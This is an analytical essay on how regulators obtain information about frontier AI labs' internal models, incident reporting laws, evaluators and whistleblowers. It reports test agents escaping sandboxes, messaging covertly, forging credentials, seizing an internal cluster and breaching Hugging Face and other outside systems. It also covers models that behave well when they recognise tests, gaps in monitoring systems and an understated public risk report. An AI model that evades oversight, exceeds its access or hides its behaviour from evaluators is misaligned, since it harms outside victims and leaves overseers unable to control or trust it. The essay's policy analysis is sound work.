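The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would cover anyone who develops advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. The bill would also forbid them to deploy a model without complying, but it defines "deploy" as releasing a model or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". The ban would therefore not apply to a company that kept its model in-house. The company might still have to hand over materials, but only if the department knew to ask for them. In November 2026 Pistillo and colleagues still listed the bill only as introduced.

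A newer House bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). This would be a strong power, but the Secretary would first have to learn of the risk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* explains that the sponsors want national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill's treatment of internal use could therefore eventually matter more than California's.

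Existing law may cover more internal use than the narrow definitions suggest. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviews more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. It reports that in most cases "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use. An authority working under one of those texts might not need a new law to cover internal models.

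That finding concerns how definitions could be read, though, and a company facing a large fine would argue for the narrow reading. Stix and colleagues published in April 2025, before California and New York had settled their definitions and the senators had introduced their bill. All three now define "deploy" as involving someone outside the company. The broad reading therefore helps most with older or vaguer texts, and with the EU's phrase "own use".

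### A model that changes every week

Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer from the earlier examples, has annual revenue of $2 billion and offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin. It trains a 500-billion-parameter model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Tarn never releases the model, but from January 2027, after New York's law takes effect, researchers in all three offices use it to write code and plan experiments.

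Every week Tarn fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens drawn from its researchers' work. Each round takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁰ = 3 × 10²² FLOP. The 13 rounds in a quarter take 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 0.3% of the original training compute. In week five Tarn also lets the model start training runs without anyone's approval.

| Law | Duties when internal use begins | Effect of the change in week five |
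|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | If own use counts as placing on the market: notification, safety evaluations, documentation and incident reports. If not, the duties for models do not apply | If Tarn has signed the code, it updates its model report if it judges that the change materially undermines its safety case |
| California | A framework covering internal risks, a review before extensive use and quarterly summaries, but no public transparency report because Tarn has not deployed the model | New disclosure only if Tarn's own criteria call for it |
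| New York | Much the same as California, plus registration | Much the same as California |
| Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Materials on request, if the model counts as being for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The deployment ban does not apply | None unless the department asks |

California's Office of Emergency Services might first read about the new permission at the end of week 13, after eight more rounds of fine-tuning, and only if Tarn's risk assessment covered the permission and the summary mentioned it. Tarn could comply with every clear requirement and still leave the state with out-of-date information about the model. If Tarn left out something important, the first sign would probably be an incident or a complaint from an employee.

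### Better triggers

One remedy is to base duties on what a model does. Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether it does important work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. Tarn's model would be covered whatever Tarn called it, and the new permission in week five could require a fresh assessment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) goes further, raising the possibility of requiring independent evaluation before a company uses a system internally. But an authority would still rely on the company to admit that its model met the description.

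California may move in this direction. According to Pistillo and colleagues, its Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state require developers to report how far they have automated their research. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the recommendations also include independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These are still proposals, but the governor-elect has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

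A mechanical trigger would be easier to check. Kwon and Casper mention a limit on cumulative inference compute, which an authority could compare with records of chip use. Suppose a law defined extensive internal use as more than 10²⁴ FLOP of inference in a quarter. Tarn's model would reach that limit after generating about a trillion tokens, or about 370,000 tokens a day for each of 30,000 agents. But a distilled model with 30 billion parameters could generate nearly 17 trillion tokens before reaching the same limit, and it might be almost as useful for some research tasks.

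## Obtaining reports from developers

Even when a law covers a developer, the authority depends on the developer for most of what it learns. Developers submit standing reports on a schedule or with each new model, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and incident reports after a particular failure. The authority can also choose the subject by sending its own questions, but it has to know enough to decide what to ask.

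### Standing reports

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to review it at least once a year. They must also publish a transparency report with each frontier model they release. New York will require much the same from January 2027. In the EU, developers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, and those that have signed the code of practice also send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model.

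California lets developers decide most of what goes into their frameworks but requires them to follow what they write. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule at least three times. OpenAI's framework, published in May, commits it to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI is supposed to assign each risk a tier from one to three, which determines the precautions it takes. It then released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but its published reports on them gave no tiers.

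OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its separate Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the May framework as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. This answer is reasonable for cyber offence, since OpenAI published a rating for Astra ("critical", its highest), but poor for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover. Still, OpenAI may have made assessments that it did not publish, and missing tiers do not show that a model was dangerous.

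The Midas Project was able to make its complaint because the documents it compared were public. Nobody outside the state government could compare the confidential quarterly summaries of internal risks in the same way. But because a company that promises less has fewer promises to break, public complaints like this one may lead developers to write vaguer frameworks.

### Registration

An authority can easily overlook a missing report if it does not know which companies should report. When California's Office of Emergency Services receives no report from a company, the company may have nothing to report, may not be covered by the law or may be ignoring it.

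New York's law will require large frontier developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can then check the reports it receives against its list of registered developers. If Tarn, the imaginary developer from the earlier examples, registered in January and sent no summary for the first quarter, the office would see in April that the summary was missing and could ask Tarn for it. The list helps less with incident reports, because a registered company that sends none may have had no incidents.

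### What counts as an incident

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, in which case the report goes to a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, from January 2027 | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
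| EU | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; for signatories of the code, five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

These deadlines apply only to events that meet the legal definition. California's Act lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
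- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An AI agent could therefore break into another company's systems and copy its data without triggering a report, as long as nobody got hurt and the damage stayed well below $1 billion.

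### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that almost everything known about the incident comes from OpenAI, the company responsible for it. However, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated the models' behaviour.

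According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, while the company was training several research models it did not plan to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service. It blocked a known route, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. The leaders of this response did not know about the agents' improvised message board.

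The agents were back online by 8 July. Some were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and they searched other companies' systems for the answers. From 11 July they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026). An alert on OpenAI's own network on 19 July led its investigators to the agents, and they connected the agents to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' involvement on 21 July. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. The full technical report followed on 26 August.

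The police therefore heard about the intrusion from the victim before OpenAI's investigators had connected it to their own agents. OpenAI would probably have discovered the attack anyway, since the 19 July alert came from its own network. But a victim with weaker security might not have noticed the intrusion, and the authorities would have had to rely on OpenAI alone.

It is less clear how the EU found out. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from "a company blog post", according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, so the complaint is at most about timing.

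### Below California's threshold

California said that the intrusion did not meet Senate Bill 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The definition supports this conclusion, because no deaths or injuries were reported and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

The clause on deception comes closest to fitting. The agents got around OpenAI's controls and at one point forged administrator credentials. OpenAI could reply that it was running a hacking test, so it had set out to provoke hacking. An authority could answer that the test was supposed to measure attacks on practice targets, not evasion of OpenAI's own controls. The authority would still have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to do without OpenAI's data.

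In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined such an incident as conduct that "could bypass" another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information.

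The proposed definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and because it says "could", a report would not have to wait for proof of harm. But it covers only attacks on other companies. It would leave out the same agents gaining full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI between 13 and 19 July, which an authority worried about losing control of AI would surely want to know about.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, also wrote an earlier bill, SB 1047, which he thinks Governor Newsom should have signed. It set a 72-hour deadline for reports and covered more kinds of events. An event counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model acted without a user's request or because the developer's controls failed badly. Under that bill, the dispute in this case would have been over how much the risk had increased, and no injury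 would have been required.

The state eventually demanded information by other means. Its attorney general opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its model security, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that he sued the company on 16 November, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack. A subpoena can obtain far more information than an incident report, but this one came more than two months after the attack, and only because the attack was already public.

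### Testing exemptions in the EU

European lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act's exemption for testing before release probably means OpenAI had no duty to report it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

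The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the exemption applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. One view is that the developer was still running a laboratory test, because that was all it intended. Another is that the test became a real-world one as soon as the agents reached somebody else's servers. The second view fits the purpose of incident reporting better, because most incidents are unintended.

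The EU's case is also stronger because a released model happened to be involved. A model that OpenAI never released did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a product available in Europe, reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI clearly had duties for Sol. If the unreleased model had acted alone, the AI Office would have had to win either the argument about the exemption or the earlier one about whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market.

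### When the clock starts

Even with a clear definition, a large company can delay reporting an incident because it discovers the incident in stages. The table applies three of the deadlines to three dates that might count as OpenAI's discovery of the problem. The New York deadline is hypothetical because that law was not yet in force.

| Date of discovery | New York's 72 hours | EU code's five days | California's 15 days |
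|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: staff examine the alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: security incident opened | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: link to Hugging Face established | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

OpenAI's public statement of 21 July would have met every deadline in the last row. In the first two rows, the New York and EU deadlines fall before the agents started running code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. A report filed by those deadlines could not have mentioned Hugging Face, but it might have prompted an official to ask why OpenAI was restarting the tests.

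No law clearly required such an early report, because the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. Shortening California's deadline would not change this unless the legislature also widened the definition to include warning signs. But developers would then send many more reports about minor misbehaviour, and officials would have to sort them. *Trust but Verify* lists this sorting among the choices California faces as it implements the law.

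### Late and missing reports

Other incidents from 2026 reached the authorities later, or in a less useful form. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, but its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

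The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki incident but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company met the "without undue delay" standard. Euractiv, however, wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. A public register showing only the date and subject of each report would settle such disagreements without exposing secrets.

It is also unclear which deadline applied. The agents stole nothing from the wiki and caused no measurable harm, so the incident does not fit neatly into the code's categories. It still showed that agents could coordinate unnoticed on somebody else's website, which an authority would find useful to know before a more damaging case.

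In September, independent researchers also reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. If OpenAI's account is right, it may have had nothing to report, but the AI Office would need the logs to check that account.

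In Australia the delay was longer. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, and nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". American and European reporting rules offer little help in a case like this, because developers report to their own regulators, and even a prompt report to authorities in California or the EU would not necessarily have reached the Australian government.

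### The EU's first requests for information

An authority that suspects a developer's report is incomplete can ask for more information. The AI Office began holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers in August 2025, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as its "first tool of choice". These talks are cooperative, and the office could not penalise a developer that gave poor answers. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and under Article 91 of the AI Act it can now send a formal request that specifies the information it wants and sets a deadline.

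The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Mätzler writes that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was less simple than the title suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

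Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, would not name the recipients. She told Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that they included some developers of the most advanced models, but not all of them, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. The questions covered:

- digital and physical security, including protection against theft of a model by people or by AI
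- how much access outside evaluators get
- what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of their models after release

The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It chose those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions. These were good targets for a first round because the office could see that a public document was missing. If a company does not answer a formal request, the Commission can send another, and the company can be fined if it still does not answer.

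In October the EU AI Office sent requests about the summer's incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for still more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

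The office had to ask how many incidents there had been because it had no independent count. Four months after the Hugging Face attack, it still relied on the companies for basic facts. The Commission can fine a company for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request, but to catch a false answer, the office needs other evidence, such as logs, a victim's records or an employee's account.

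OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and had not commented on their content. Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. They suggested the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research, although legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such failures.

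## Checking reports with evaluators, auditors and employees

An outsider who doubts a developer's report can test the model, read the company's internal records or talk to its staff. Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer, tells a regulator that its new model cannot help a novice build a weapon, that its staff began using the model on 1 March, and that it has trained no other model of that size. A test could disprove the claim about weapons but not the date, which the regulator would have to check in access logs. If Tarn had kept a second model out of its records, the regulator would probably need an engineer willing to disclose it.

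| Evidence | Access it needs | False statements it could expose | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the model | The model itself, ideally also without its safeguards | "It can't do this", "our filter blocks that" | The developer supplies a different version, or the model recognises the test |
| Internal records | Training logs, test results, usage data, drafts of reports | Wrong figures, omitted results, false dates | The developer withholds or alters records |
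| Staff | Private interviews, or a safe way to make contact | Omissions, undeclared models, decisions nobody wrote down | People are mistaken, uninformed or afraid |

### Testing the model

An evaluator can send a model questions through an API, an interface that passes requests to the developer's machines. This costs little and keeps the weights secret, but the developer can see the questions and controls which version of the model answers them. An evaluator who has the weights can run the model privately, retrain it to remove its refusals and take as long as the work needs. But the evaluator then needs enough chips to run the model, and the developer has to trust the evaluator to keep the very valuable weights secret.

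Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's answers to information requests are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If the model is unreleased, the Office might first have to establish that the Act covers internal use.

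The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, depend on voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026 the White House added another voluntary arrangement through Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

In July, Senator Mark Warner proposed making such access compulsory. His Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model's weights, and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before introducing the model into commerce (Apte, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*). After a seven-day warning, a developer that failed to provide access could be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available without the NSA's guidance.

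The NSA could not, however, block a release or make a developer fix what the tests found. The bill also does not say what happens if the agency needs more than 21 days. The bill defines a frontier model by dangerous capabilities instead of compute, so a developer would have to judge whether its model was covered before the government had tested it. Since the duty begins when a model enters commerce, the bill might not cover a model that its developer used only internally. Apte and colleagues thought Congress was unlikely to pass Warner's bills in their current form before the session ended.

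Even with full access, an evaluator may learn little from a good result if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Some models state in their output that an evaluator may be testing them.

A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, so its results can still be useful despite such remarks. But if a misbehaving model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, a pass would be weak evidence that the model is safe to use. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in real use, and has a test that catches such models 80% of the time and never fails a well-behaved one. If the model passes, the evaluator's estimate should fall to about 2%. Now suppose that a misbehaving model recognises the test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. The test would then catch it only about 3% of the time, and a pass would lower the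 estimate to just 9.7%.

Records of the model's ordinary work can help here, because they show what it did when nobody had staged a test.

### Examining internal records

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports using non-public material. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", an error that no test of the model would have exposed. It also found that the survey was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. METR judged that the report had not established its conclusion, but accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since.

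METR did a much larger study that autumn. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of Anthropic's models. The company also provided training metrics, the compute used in each area of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

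*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees. With these dates, METR could put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the released ones.

Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks whose results are easy to grade, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers'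 models gave 1.4. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If that is right, a regulator who watched only Anthropic's chips would have missed the change.

### The August risk report

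Anthropic had published its own account of the speed-up in August. According to Brinsa, the company acknowledged in the public version of its risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

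METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's sentence was literally consistent with its central estimate of 1.97, which is less than two, but it did not show how close the estimate was to two. That mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

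In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the unredacted report, judged that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

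### What access by consent can deliver

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to METR, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed, and it included a table of what it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

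Anthropic has a serious reason to withhold the evidence from the public, because a detailed account of how to double the pace of AI research might help competitors do the same. But a regulator bound to secrecy could still read all of it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

Besides controlling redactions, Anthropic could decline individual requests. Halfway through the project, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic publishes figures on its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and promises there that outside evaluators will monitor such measures, but METR's study did not verify the split.

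An evaluator that depends on companies' invitations also has a reason to soften its criticism. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR published an unwelcome finding despite these weaknesses, and it saw far more than any regulator is known to have obtained. A review that depends on consent works well when the company wants to be believed, or at least does not mind being corrected. A dishonest company could refuse, or let the evaluators in but withhold the important records. After publishing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR said that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

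### Independent audits and the gap in SB 53

An audit compares what a company does with a written standard, such as a law or the company's own safety framework. California's Senate Bill 53 does not require audits. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but does not require anyone to check for them. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but if it uses none, it can comply by saying so. The law therefore provides no independent way to check the public documents, which is the criticism Kwon and Casper make about the confidential summaries.

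*Trust but Verify* defends the law as a first step. It argues that companies hold most of the expertise and that AI changes too fast for legislators to specify the right precautions in advance. The law therefore leaves the precautions to developers but lets government bodies verify developers' claims. The paper recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

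This answers the charge that the law is useless better than the charge that its checks are not systematic, because the attorney general can investigate a suspicious statement only after somebody has noticed it. The field is also small. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives developers' reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

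There are several ways to make checks routine. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have required a yearly audit by an independent firm. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, but allows exceptions, such as when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. Apte and colleagues report that leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could have permanent staff and standing access, but the companies it oversaw might also fund it.

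Anthropic has chosen to embed evaluators. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, social ties to the people it assesses, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges wrote before METR's November reports, which make the complaint about independence look too broad. The complaint about authority is better supported,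 given the dropped check and the redactions.

Auditors also need to check whether a company has fixed the problems they found. In a three-week search, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had patched those affecting the system in use, but METR had not verified this. An auditor who returned each year could test the patches.

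### Interviews

Interviews are most useful when the interviewer can compare the answers with records or other employees' answers. An inspector at Tarn might ask two engineers separately which cluster a training run used, who approved it and where the logs are, and then request those logs. If the answers conflicted, the inspector would know what to investigate, though not yet who was right. The company should not choose all the interviewees or have a manager in the room.

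Staff can report particular events more reliably than overall trends. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's overall progress was only about twice as fast. These estimates measure different things, since an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result. But an interviewer who asked only about personal productivity would get a very misleading picture of the company's overall progress. Staff also disagreed about causes. One researcher described trying many more ideas with AI's help, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

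### Who can report safely

Unlike an interviewer, who has to know which company to visit, a whistleblower can reveal a problem that no authority had thought to ask about, including a model or cluster missing from every record.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. An engineer who maintains Tarn's clusters would know about an undeclared training run but might not be a covered employee. California's general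 whistleblower law could still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected legal violation to the government.

In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened a secure online tool for reporting suspected violations anonymously. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected employees, contractors and job applicants who report breaches of the AI Act. Someone in San Francisco can use the tool too, but European law would probably do little to stop an American employer from dismissing them.

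### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI raised the question of whether staff can safely talk to outside evaluators. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a statement that OpenAI's investigation had found they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

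The three denied this in an open letter on 8 October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, they warned that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

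OpenAI answered the next day that the researchers had violated clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not disclosed what information they shared, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even if the recipient means well. But if OpenAI's rules for talking to METR were unclear, other employees may now avoid such conversations altogether.

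SB 53's whistleblower clause would offer little help in a case like Korbak's, because its list of recipients does not include private evaluators. A law that relied on outside evaluators could fix this by protecting employees who truthfully answer an approved evaluator's questions, and by specifying in advance how they should handle secrets.

Fear of dismissal can greatly reduce an authority's chance of hearing about a violation. Suppose that 20 people at Tarn know about an undeclared training run, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a well-publicised dismissal cut each person's chance of reporting to 1%, the chance of at least one report would fall to about 18%.

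## Finding AI data centres and tracking chips

If no employee reports a hidden cluster, an authority has to look for it. It can search for the site, which needs land, electricity and cooling, or follow the chips from the factory. Searching works well for very large sites but badly for small ones. Following the chips could work for sites of any size, but smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips past US export controls.

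### How size affects visibility

An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and the cooling. A cluster of 100,000 draws about 140 MW and needs a large substation and high-voltage lines that anyone studying the grid can see. A cluster of 1,000 draws about 1.4 MW, about as much as 1,300 American homes, and looks like an ordinary server room.

The table also includes ratings from a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), rates how useful each search method would be to a government looking for clusters on its own territory.

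| H100s | Power | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation | Satellite and aerial images | Sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 29 days | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 289 days | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 8 years | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 79 years | Not useful | Somewhat useful |

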